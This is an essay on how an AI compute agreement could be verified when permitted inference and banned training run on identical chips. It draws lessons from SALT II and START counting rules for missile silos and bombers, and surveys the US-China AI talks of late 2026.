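# Verifying AI agreements when permitted and prohibited uses share the same hardware

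## Why identical hardware makes an AI agreement hard to verify

An arms control agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would probably allow some uses of computing hardware and ban others. For example, two states might agree to keep running their existing AI models, so that the hospitals and banks that depend on them lose nothing, but to train no larger ones. If an inspector from one state visits a data centre in the other and finds ten thousand chips running, the host may say that they are answering customers' questions, and that may well be true. But the same chips, with the same cables and cooling, could also be training a banned model, and the inspector cannot tell by looking whether they are.

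The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects powerful AI built under present conditions to kill everyone, has studied how states might verify an AI agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary* of that work, most chips that run AI can also train it, so a ban on large training runs needs a way to check an operator's claim that "I'm only using these chips for inference". Inspectors under a published draft agreement on superintelligence would face much the same problem. Cold War negotiators faced a related one, because a silo, bomber or rocket stage that fell under a limit could look just like one that did not.

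### Chips, weights, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. To add up computing capacity across different chips, analysts usually convert it into "H100-equivalents", named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Large data centres hold tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips. A fast network, called the interconnect, carries data between the chips so that many can work on one problem.

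A trained model is a file of weights, billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. To use the model, a computer turns text into numbers, multiplies them through the weights, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Running the model this way, with its weights fixed, is called inference, and it happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question. Training is the computation that sets or changes the weights. The computer runs the model forward on text, just as in inference, and measures the error in its prediction. It then works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats the cycle over trillions of tokens.

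Training therefore includes inference, and the backward step adds about twice as much arithmetic of the same kind. This gives the common rule of thumb that a model with N weights needs roughly 2N operations per token for inference and roughly 6N for training. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the inspector's hall of ten thousand H100s would finish in 1.5 million seconds, a little over seventeen days. An inspector who came once a month could miss the whole run. In theory, the same hall could instead process thirty trillion tokens for customers in those seventeen days. The operator can switch between the two jobs without moving a rack or changing a part.

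An agreement might single out training because the most capable models tend to be those that took the most computation to train. Training computation is therefore a useful proxy for capability, though MIRI concedes it is an imperfect one. The boundary between training and inference has also become less clear than the definitions suggest. Developers now do part of their training by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training program strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take a large share of the computation. An agreement that permits inference would have to specify whether it permits inference done as part of training.

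The two activities leave different traces. Large training runs need heavy traffic between groups of chips, and their power draw follows a distinctive pattern. A verifier who could watch sample workloads at a site might learn which patterns go with harmless use. Operators could also log what their chips did, and inspectors could rerun a fraction of the logged work on machines that both sides trust. MIRI rates logging with reruns as potentially strong evidence. It is more doubtful about outside signals such as power draw, because an operator who knows what the inspector measures can try to disguise it, and because better algorithms and training methods keep changing what a banned run looks like.

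Chip design might one day make verification easier. Some firms already sell chips specialised for inference, such as Groq's and Sohu. MIRI expects these to be inefficient at the main phase of training, if they work for it at all, but warns that a determined state might use them anyway. An agreement could rely only on chips designed to make training impossible, which are harder to build than chips that are just inefficient at it.

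### What it means to verify

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* defines verification as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying with an agreement. This doesn't require certainty. The United States has in the past deemed a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. A missile build-up might be slow enough for analysts to notice it halfway through. It is less clear what "in time" means for a data center, where a training run can take under three weeks and produces a file that the operator can copy.

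Evidence of compliance comes largely from declarations, national technical means and on-site inspections. In declarations, each side reports what it has and where. National technical means are a state's own monitoring systems outside the other's territory, mainly photographic satellites but also radar and electronic surveillance. In on-site inspections, each side sends people into the other's facilities. New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear forces, used all three. In its first eleven months, the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia, and Russia carried out 17 in the United States.

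Treaty terms can also make verification easier. The parties can promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, or to keep all weapons the treaty limits at named sites, so that a single missile anywhere else is evidence of a violation. The evidence analysts provide is still incomplete. According to the Congressional Research Service, political leaders judge what it shows and whether the gaps are tolerable.

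A state can cheat by misusing a site it has declared or by building one it has not, and the two are detected by different methods. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of nuclear agreements on both. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check declared nuclear facilities by measuring material, confirming building layouts and running cameras. For undeclared facilities, they depend much more on tips from national intelligence agencies, and then investigate the suspect site. The agency's older system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while inspections were going on, and the shock led governments to strengthen the system greatly.

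The stronger systems that followed, along with the best ones for missile limits and nuclear test bans, have no known major failure and detected every known attempt at a serious violation. This record is encouraging but thin, because Baker counts few known attempts and undetected violations would not appear in the count.

For AI, the equivalent of hidden-site cheating is keeping chips in an undeclared warehouse. Close monitoring of large data centres would push cheaters towards hidden sites by giving them a reason to learn how to spread one training run over many small ones. MIRI therefore recommends tracking chips more than buildings. Many data centres train no AI, and the chip supply chain is easier to monitor because few companies can make the chips. Inspectors could count chips by hand with today's technology. A chip could also report its rough location by exchanging signals with several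 distant servers and timing the delay, but a well-equipped attacker could currently extract the chip's secret key and fake the answer.

None of this helps the inspector in the opening example, who knows exactly where the ten thousand chips are. Shared hardware makes cheating at declared sites harder to detect than cheating at undeclared ones. The reverse was true of nuclear verification, where inspectors handled declared sites best.

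Baker is nonetheless fairly optimistic. The main obstacles are secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent, and Baker argues that for each one, states have accepted something as bad or worse before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so states ought to be able to tolerate disclosing where their data centres are. Every strong nuclear verification system also grew out of a weaker one, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for the long-range missiles that mattered more. This optimism depends on someone first developing an affordable way to check what a chip has done without exposing the owner's software and data. Without one, the comparison with nuclear inspections would be much weaker, because the trade-off between transparency and secrecy would be much steeper for computing.

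### Missiles, bombers and the rules for counting them

In the US-Soviet treaties, strategic weapons were the long-range systems that each superpower could use to strike the other's homeland. A launcher holds and fires a missile, and can be an underground concrete silo, a submarine tube or a heavy truck. A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns for a few minutes and then coasts, mostly through space, towards its target. The warhead is the nuclear explosive on top, and the re-entry vehicle is the heat-resistant cone that carries it back down through the atmosphere. From about 1970 both sides fitted missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. A heavy bomber is a long-range aircraft that can carry bombs or cruise missiles. A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless jet, with a nuclear or conventional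 warhead, that flies through the air all the way to its target.

Satellite images can show how many missile silos there are, but not whether a missile's nose cone covers one re-entry vehicle or ten, or what hangs inside a closed bomb bay. Much of the ingenuity in nuclear arms treaties went into making these hidden contents matter less.

A counting rule is an agreed convention for what counts as one unit toward a limit, regardless of what an item actually contains. Under attribution, the parties assign each item a fixed number, such as ten warheads per bomber, instead of counting its actual load. Under a type rule, if one item of a type has shown a capability, every item of that type counts as having it.

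Other methods allow similar items to be treated differently. The parties can agree on a distinguishing feature. A functionally related observable difference shows whether an item can perform the limited mission, while an externally observable difference only tells two variants apart and need not affect what either can do. The parties can use such a feature, or list an item by name, to exempt a look-alike, which resembles a limited item from the outside but lacks its capability. They can also convert a limited item by removing the capability, so that it no longer counts toward the limit. Finally, inspectors can visit to check whether the declared facts are true.

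A strict type rule counts every chip that can train a large model as a training chip, so the inspector doesn't have to guess how each one is used. The first problem with applying this rule to AI is that the limit on training chips would also cover chips in hospitals and banks, taking away uses that both states meant the agreement to protect.

### Where the talks stood in early December 2026

No two governments have had to solve this problem yet. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed to talk about AI but have published no agreement that limits computing. In May 2026, after President Trump's visit to China, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry had confirmed the talks. In late September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a standing dialogue on "risks and benefits",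 with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese State Council's text next to the American one. The two match almost clause for clause, but the Chinese text says "AI" throughout. The difference in name is small, but arms control depends on shared definitions.

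Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the September measures as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that lower the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. Lonergan argues that they are not arms control because they restrain neither country's AI development and include no means of verification or enforcement.

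The dialogue seems to have started. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, attributed the news to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 November. Eight days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's official account had a single line on AI, calling for it to stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent added that the two leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a rule would cover who makes military decisions but would not limit the size of training runs.

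Other events that week made a joint limit on computing seem less likely. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the Shenzhen summit, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and AsiaOne lists tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

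## Missile silos that looked the same under SALT II

In the 1970s Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a treaty, SALT II, that would put a special ceiling on missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). In two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine, near the towns of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, some silos held missiles with MIRVs and others held older missiles without them. American analysts could not tell the silos apart from space, so the two governments agreed to count every silo in both fields as if it held a missile with MIRVs.

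The United States cared about that ceiling because it feared for its silos. A missile with one warhead can destroy at most one silo, so an attacker must use at least as many missiles as it destroys. With MIRVs, it can use fewer. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Americans debating the issue in the late 1970s often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able, in theory, to destroy about 90 per cent of the US force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) with as few as 210 of its own 1,400. The fear dominated the talks, though it was probably overdone, since American submarines and bombers could still have struck back with enormous force.

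### How two fields became a special case

President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on the outline of the treaty at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be MIRVed systems, according to an official negotiating history on the Aerospace Corporation's website (2021). They left the question of how to verify the second limit for later. A year later, American negotiating papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library still listed MIRV verification as unresolved.

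In October 1972, the two fields had 120 launchers for the SS-11, an older missile without MIRVs, according to an intelligence estimate on the document site The Black Vault. The Soviet Union then began replacing the SS-11 across the country with the SS-19, which could carry six warheads. The size of a silo was a poor guide to which missile was inside. The SS-19 was much bulkier than the SS-11, at about 100 cubic metres against 69, yet Soviet engineers fitted it into silos whose dimensions had grown by no more than 10 to 15 per cent, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978).

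By September 1976 the fields had 180 launchers. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Iklé told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that all 180 were of the type Americans associated with the SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-11s and some SS-19s, with "no hard evidence on the mix". Soviet negotiators said only that more of the launchers held missiles without MIRVs than missiles with them. If the 120 older launchers still held SS-11s, and the Soviet Union had built the other 60 for SS-19s, then two thirds held missiles without MIRVs. That split fits the Soviet statement, but it is inferred from two counts taken four years apart.

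Iklé reported mostly good news. The Soviet delegation had just offered to count every launcher for the three new Soviet ICBMs, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, toward the MIRV limit, regardless of which missile it held. The delegation asked for an exception only at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. Until then, the Americans had worried that SS-11s in SS-19 launchers would be a problem everywhere.

The exception lasted a year. On 22 September 1977 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered a separate ceiling of 820 on ICBMs with MIRVs, close to the 800 that Washington wanted, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day. President Jimmy Carter accepted 820 the next day, but asked that it include all the launchers in the two fields. The Soviet minutes, in the Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter*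 (1977), show that Gromyko complained of how much Moscow had already given up by agreeing that if a missile had flown "even once" with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count. Carter replied that this was hardly a one-sided concession, because otherwise someone would have to check every missile.

Gromyko returned a few days later with Moscow's answer, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that evening. He called the American worry about the two fields "artificially contrived", arguing that US satellites could recognize MIRV launchers by their visible features. He nevertheless agreed to count all the launchers in both areas toward the limit of 820, a decision he described as "quite painful". In exchange, he expected Carter to keep his word that there would be no separate cap on putting MIRVs on the largest Soviet missiles.

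Iklé's memorandum suggests that the American worry was not contrived. He was writing in secret to a colleague, a year before Gromyko made the charge, and had no reason to feign ignorance of what the silos held. But the episode shows a weakness in any rule that lets one side's doubts add to the other side's count, because the first side then has a reason to go on doubting.

### The rule in Article II(5)

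The Federation of American Scientists hosts the final wording online as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979). Article II(5) and its attached understandings contain two type rules, one for missiles and one for launchers.

Under the missile rule, a type counted as MIRVed once its owner had flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, even if the owner had also tested it with only one. Re-entry vehicles were independently targetable if, after they separated from the booster, on-board devices steered them to separate aim points along unrelated paths. The negotiators added a clause to cover steering devices not yet invented. They also named the three American and four Soviet types that already qualified, so the status of those types was settled at signature.

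Under the launcher rule, if one launcher had contained or launched a MIRVed missile, all launchers of its type counted as MIRV launchers, except test and training launchers.

The two rules apply in sequence. Once the Soviet Union flight-tested an SS-19 with several warheads, every SS-19 counted as a MIRVed missile. Any silo that held an SS-19 then counted as a MIRV launcher, and so did every other silo of the same type, even one that held an SS-11. Counting the launchers therefore didn't require anyone to look under a nose cone or inside a silo.

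The dispute over Derazhnya and Pervomaysk arose at the last link, because Article II does not define a launcher "type". The United States considered the 180 silos there to be one type, while the Soviet Union held that they were two types located near each other. The negotiators never resolved this. Instead, they wrote a separate understanding that all ICBM launchers "in the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk areas" counted, so the silos came under the limit because of their location. They similarly agreed not to count 177 half-dismantled American launchers for the obsolete Atlas and Titan I missiles.

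The negotiators added a rule to keep the dispute from recurring. In January 1978, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, instructed the delegation that Washington could accept a settlement of the "one type/two types issue" if missiles with and without MIRVs would no longer go into launchers "that have the same external appearance" (Brzezinski 1978, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*).

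The treaty made this the owner's duty. If either side built or converted a launcher after the treaty entered into force, or significantly changed its visible structure, the design had to show from outside whether it was for missiles with MIRVs. The same rule applied to submarines. But programmes already under way at signature were exempt, so the Soviet Union could finish rebuilding its existing silos without redesigning them. Because the treaty also banned new fixed ICBM launchers, the duty would have applied on land mainly to conversions.

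The negotiators also applied the type rule to cruise missiles and bombers. If one cruise missile flew more than 600 kilometres, every missile of its type counted as long-range. The rule for bombers was similar, with exceptions for visible differences.

### What over-counting cost

The treaty had several ceilings, one inside another. The two sides exchanged agreed figures for their forces as of 1 November 1978, which FAS (1979) reproduces. The totals below are sums of those figures.

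| What counted | Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers of ICBMs with MIRVs | 820 | 550 | 576 |
| Those plus submarine launchers of missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 | 1,046 | 704 |
| Those plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,046 | 704 |
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 | 2,284 | 2,504 |

On these figures, the over-count did not constrain the Soviet Union at first. It was 244 launchers below the ceiling of 820, and still 212 below in June 1979, when its count had risen to 608. The limit that required immediate cuts covered all launchers and bombers, and each silo counted as one toward it regardless of which missile it held.

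The clause naming the two fields would have constrained the Soviet Union later. If 120 silos there kept their SS-11s, the Soviet Union could have deployed only 700 ICBMs with MIRVs before its count reached 820. Gromyko and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had been haggling over the difference between 800 and 820, so the clause could have affected six times as many missiles as the difference they were negotiating.

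The Soviet Union could replace the SS-11s in the two fields with SS-19s without changing its count, because the silos already counted as MIRV launchers. At six warheads a missile, that would have put up to 720 independently aimed warheads there. Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, an analysis for the US Congress, saw the same incentive in the stricter warhead rules that Washington was considering by then. If a missile is counted at its maximum load whatever it carries, its owner may as well deploy that load, so a type rule can keep the count reliable and still encourage the capability it limits.

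### The Minuteman silos

The United States had a similar mixture. Its 1,054 ICBM launchers included 550 for the Minuteman III, which carried MIRVs, and 450 for the Minuteman II, which had a single warhead and sat in much the same kind of silo. The rest held Titan IIs. The agreed data list only 550 of these launchers as MIRVed, so the Soviet Union accepted that the Minuteman II silos did not count as MIRV launchers.

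If the negotiators had agreed to treat silos that look alike as one type, the American total would have been 1,000, or 180 over the ceiling, and the United States would have had to retire missiles or rebuild silos to comply. Counting the two Soviet fields by name avoided this, as did applying the rule on external appearance only to future work. Brzezinski's instructions do not give this as a reason for the compromise, but American officials almost certainly noticed it.

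The rule was worded even-handedly, but in practice it penalized only one side, even though both had silos that looked alike. An AI agreement could easily become one-sided in the same way, with each government wanting to count the other's general-purpose chips by their capabilities and its own by their current use.

### What the rule depends on

The rule works only if the other side can see the test that triggers it, and missile tests are hard to hide. According to Lowenthal, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told the Senate that a weapon needs 20 to 30 test flights before its owner can rely on it, and that the United States could monitor enough of them. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), written by Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, describes how. Infrared satellites detected the exhaust at launch, radars tracked the missile, and ships near the impact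 area watched the re-entry vehicles arrive. Analysts could count the warheads directly by radar or infer the number from the movements of the "bus", the small upper stage that releases them one at a time.

Senator John Glenn was not convinced. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), he told Vance that the Soviet Union could flight-test a missile that released four or five warheads but had room for 50 or 75. Vance answered that nobody would take the "terribly big risk" of relying on a system they had not tested. That is a good answer for a weapon that must work the first time in a nuclear war, but a weaker one for AI training, because a developer can restart a run that crashes.

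Carter had pointed out a different gap to Gromyko. A country could test a new booster by itself and later fit it with MIRVs already proven on another missile. Every part would have been tested, but the new type would never have flown with MIRVs. Carter proposed banning almost all tests of new ICBMs. Gromyko wanted to discuss only new types with MIRVs, and asked since when the United States had been "a technically underdeveloped country". The final treaty allowed each side one new type of light ICBM, which at least limited the number of boosters that could be used this way.

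The rule also depends on types not changing. A missile type takes around a decade to develop and its copies are nearly identical, so a test of one missile is good evidence about the rest. Even so, the two governments could not agree on whether 180 silos were one type or two. A software update or new cabling can change a data centre's capability, so its "type" is even harder to define.

### Could anyone verify it?

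Critics of SALT II argued that the Soviet Union had exploited every loose phrase in the 1972 agreement, SALT I, and would do so again. One of the Heritage Foundation's main examples was the SS-19, which the Soviet Union deployed as a light missile. The United States had declared that it would treat any missile much larger than the SS-11 as "heavy", but the Soviet Union had never agreed to that definition. In 1973, American analysts also spotted some 150 new silos with the blow-away doors and suspension equipment of missile silos. The Soviet Union said they were launch control posts, and the United States accepted this and closed the matter in 1977. The Heritage Foundation thought it implausible that the Soviet Union would risk installing 150 illegal missiles in plain view, but worried that the structures might be converted with little warning.

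Some of this criticism was fair, and the negotiators had learned from it. SALT I had allowed silo dimensions to grow by 10 to 15 per cent without specifying whether that meant depth, diameter or both. If both grow by 15 per cent, the silo's volume grows by about 52 per cent. SALT II instead capped the increase in volume at 32 per cent, the amount a silo gains if only its diameter grows by 15 per cent.

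A more awkward objection was that the treaty limited launchers, which can fire more than once. Compressed gas ejected the SS-17 and SS-18 from their silos before their engines lit, leaving the silos fit for reuse. In December 1978 a House panel warned that this already gave the Soviet Union a way to reload, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments*. The treaty banned systems for "rapid reload" but did not define the term. Lowenthal reported that US intelligence agencies disagreed about how quickly Soviet crews could reload a silo. The type rules did not help, since a correct count of silos does not reveal spare missiles in a warehouse.

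The administration relied on the usual American standard, which was to detect significant violations in time. In a report to the Senate committee in February 1978, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called the treaty "adequately verifiable" in that sense, but conceded that some smaller cheating might go undetected. It added that American analysts might call a chance of detection just under 50 per cent "low confidence", while a Soviet planner considering cheating would see the same odds as a high risk.

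Milburn and Watman took this further. A new weapon has to pass through development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only an even chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. That figure is too low, because it treats the stages as independent, and a state that has learned to hide one may well be better at hiding the next. Still, a missile programme does give watchers several chances to notice it over many years.

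Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States never ratified the treaty. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter and then Ronald Reagan agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. Both governments were therefore following the limits as policy. The duty to make launchers distinguishable applied only to work done after the treaty entered into force, which never happened, so it was never legally binding for any silo.

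## Bombers told apart by visible features

SALT II counted all look-alike silos. Applying the same rule to aircraft would have included planes that had other jobs. The Soviet Union used nearly the same design for its Tupolev-95 heavy bomber and its Tupolev-142, which hunted submarines. It also used 31 Myasishchev bombers as aerial refueling tankers. The United States was preparing to put long-range cruise missiles on some of its B-52s, while others would still carry only bombs. The negotiators therefore let a country exclude an aircraft from the count if it looked different from the limited kind. In 1991 the two sides were still arguing over which differences were good enough.

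Analysts had to determine whether each aircraft was a heavy bomber and whether it carried long-range cruise missiles. Bombers that carried them also fell under the tighter ceiling that covered missiles with MIRVs. By default, all aircraft of the same type were classified alike on both points, so one B-52 with such missiles would have made every B-52 count as a carrier.

### SALT II's two standards

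In January 1978 Brzezinski told the American delegation to explore an exception based on "functionally-related observable differences", which would separate heavy bombers from variants of the same aircraft, and cruise-missile carriers from everything else. The idea became the Fourth Agreed Statement to Article II of the treaty (text hosted by FAS). An aircraft that would otherwise count as a heavy bomber did not count if it had such differences indicating that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The same test applied to the mission of carrying long-range cruise missiles. The other side had to be able to verify the differences by national technical means, and the owner could help with cooperative measures.

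The negotiators relaxed the cruise-missile test for existing heavy bombers: the B-52, the B-1, the Tupolev-95 and the Myasishchev. A B-52 without cruise missiles only had to have externally observable differences from a B-52 with them. The treaty gives no reason for this, but two are likely. A B-52 without cruise missiles already counted toward the overall ceiling on launchers and bombers, so a mistake about its weapons would affect only the count under the tighter ceiling. The US Air Force also planned to convert more B-52s later, and would not have wanted to make those aircraft incapable of carrying the missiles.

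The standard matters because a visible difference is evidence for the owner's declaration only if it affects what the aircraft can do. Suppose the owner has replaced a bomber's weapons bay with a fuel tank, and that this is visible from above. The owner would have to rebuild the aircraft to cheat. If the only difference were a stripe on the tails of the cruise-missile carriers, the owner could cheat by hanging missiles on a bomber without a stripe.

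The stricter standard mattered most for aircraft outside the list of existing bombers. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) describes an American plan to put cruise missiles on wide-bodied transports, the same sort of aircraft as large airliners. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* objected that the treaty would be a "scrap of paper" if Washington could declare any aircraft it liked a heavy bomber. In the spring of 1978, the Americans suggested that minor modifications could let satellites distinguish the carriers from civilian airliners. Such changes would reassure the Soviet Union about the carriers it could see, but not about the airliners.

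### Tankers, submarine hunters and the B-52G

The Myasishchev tankers were the clearest case for a functional difference. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union was to give all 31 of them features, of its own choosing, showing that they could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The deadline was six months after the treaty entered into force, which it never did. By 1991 only a few of these aircraft remained. The two governments agreed to treat them as "former heavy bombers", a category with its own limit, except for three that the Soviet Union had converted to carry oversized cargo for its space shuttle.

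SALT II exempted the Tupolev-142 without requiring a distinguishing feature. The parties agreed that, in its then-current anti-submarine configuration, it was a different type from the listed heavy bombers. The Soviet Union could keep improving it as a submarine hunter, and the exemption set no precedent for other aircraft. This was more a political settlement than a technical finding. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, an official American commentary on the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), describes the Tupolev-142's design as "essentially identical" to that of the Tupolev-95. An exemption by name is easy to apply because analysts need only recognize the aircraft, but it offers no protection if the owner later gives the exempt aircraft a bomber's equipment.

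START's negotiators took more care over another naval plane related to the Tupolev-95, a reconnaissance aircraft known in the West as the Bear D. The Soviet Union had 37 of them. It gave assurances that they served only maritime purposes, agreed to exhibit them, and accepted restrictions on where it could base them.

The B-52G shows how the weaker standard worked. In October 1981, the US Air Force planned to equip 105 B-52Gs with cruise missiles and leave the other 67 as ordinary bombers. It marked the missile carriers with "strakelets", small fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage, according to *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Without a visible difference, the 67 ordinary bombers would have counted as carriers too.

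The strakelets also housed larger air inlets, which cooled the aircraft's systems, including those that supported the cruise missiles. If the Air Force had secretly put cruise missiles on a B-52G without strakelets, it would have had to do without that cooling or provide it another way. The strakelets were therefore partly functional, although the treaty did not require them to be.

The Air Force planned to fit strakelets to all 96 B-52Hs for $35 million, or about $365,000 each, even though its engineers confirmed that the B-52H did not need the extra cooling. Officials told the auditors that the B-52H already looked different because of its larger engines, and that the Soviet Union had recognized this during the talks. The auditors suggested a cheaper special marking, if the aircraft needed one at all.

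GAO also found that the Air Force planned to give the 67 ordinary B-52Gs the same new electronics as the carriers, including a second navigation system and a third computer that only the cruise-missile mission required. Removing them would save $21.6 million. Air Force officials replied that they would then have to revise the software and do more flight tests, and that a mixed fleet would cost more to support. The two kinds of B-52G would thus have had much the same equipment despite their visible differences. Uniform equipment is cheaper to run, so any owner, including the owner of a data centre, would have a reason to resist functional differences.

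### The Backfire

The Backfire, a Soviet medium bomber that entered service in late 1974, did not fit either standard, because the dispute was about how far it could fly. An aircraft's range depends on its fuel, its load and how the crew flies it, so a satellite cannot photograph range as it can a fairing. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* pointed out that in-flight refuelling can also quickly give a medium bomber intercontinental reach. The United States wanted the Backfire under the ceiling, but the Soviet Union insisted that it was not a strategic weapon and refused on principle to limit it in the treaty.

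The two sides then bargained over promises about how the Soviet Union would use the Backfire. According to Huisken, the Soviet Union reportedly offered in January 1976 to give up in-flight refuelling for the aircraft and to keep it away from the bases nearest the United States. In April 1978 Vance proposed a cap on the total number built, with half of them committed to attacking ships. By September the Soviet Union was willing to make a unilateral statement, while the United States wanted a joint agreement outside the treaty.

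SALT II's list of heavy bombers left out the Backfire, which the Soviet Union addressed in a separate statement. Croker (2012) includes that statement as an appendix to a study of the dispute. In *Engineer Memoirs*, a US Army oral history, one critic of the treaty calls the Backfire "an intercontinental bomber" and lists its omission among the concessions that made the agreement impossible to support.

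START's negotiators did much the same thing twelve years later. The Soviet Union made a politically but not legally binding declaration about the Backfire, and on that basis the parties did not count the aircraft as a heavy bomber. According to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the declarations, a party that breaks such a commitment faces "an appropriate political response".

Assurances like these can settle a dispute that would otherwise prevent a treaty, and perhaps that made them worth accepting. But some of the promises were very hard to check by looking at the aircraft, because a Backfire assigned to attack ships looks like any other Backfire. A promise to use ten thousand AI chips only for inference would be just as hard to check by looking at the chips.

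### What "distinguishable" meant in START

SALT II had no on-site inspections, so the differences it relied on had to be visible from space. Under START, inspectors could walk up to the aircraft, and the negotiators wrote a new test that made use of this access. Two items were "distinguishable" if they could be told apart by the totality of their functional and external differences. Those differences had to be observable by national technical means or, if the inspecting side considered such observations inconclusive, visible during an inspection.

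The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that there always had to be a functional difference, because that makes one item "truly different from another". If the functional difference was hidden inside the aircraft, the owner had to add an external one as well, which had to be visible to inspectors but not necessarily to satellites. Under SALT II, an external difference had been able to take the place of a functional one.

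The owner also chose the features. This was a concession to secrecy and convenience, but it meant the owner could choose something trivial. Soviet negotiators complained that the American features would be inadequate. In July 1991 the Americans stated for the record that each side had a responsibility to choose "meaningful" ones. A side that was still dissatisfied could complain to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which the treaty set up for such disputes.

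START required less than SALT II in one respect. Under SALT II, a functional difference had to indicate that an aircraft could not perform a mission, while START's categories depended on whether a bomber was equipped for a weapon. Soviet negotiators wanted "not equipped" to mean that the owner could not equip the aircraft, but the two sides agreed to reject that reading. A bomber could therefore qualify as "not equipped" for cruise missiles even if a workshop could fit them later. START compensated by allowing inspectors to return and check again.

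Under START, if some bombers of a type had long-range nuclear cruise missiles, the others of that type also counted as carriers, with more warheads each, unless they were distinguishable. No American B-2 counted as a carrier as long as the United States never flight-tested such a missile from one.

Each side first had to show the other how its bombers differed. The State Department's *Procedures for Inspections of Heavy Bombers, Former Heavy Bombers, Long-Range ALCMs* (air-launched cruise missiles) describes the process. For a type that had test-launched a long-range nuclear cruise missile, the owner parked one bomber of each category and variant close together, along with one missile of each type. An escort pointed out the distinguishing features in photographs or slides and in drawings, and the inspectors could measure those features and compare the results with the declared figures. The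 inspectors had no right to examine unrelated parts of the interior, and the owner could cover an aircraft as long as the relevant features stayed visible and measurable.

Inspectors later checked the bombers at their bases against the same features. They could also choose one bomber that was not supposed to carry cruise missiles under its wings and have the escort remove one pylon, the bracket that holds weapons there. Visits to bombers on alert were shorter, limited to four inspectors and 30 minutes. If the weapons bay was large enough for a long-range cruise missile, the inspectors looked into it from outside.

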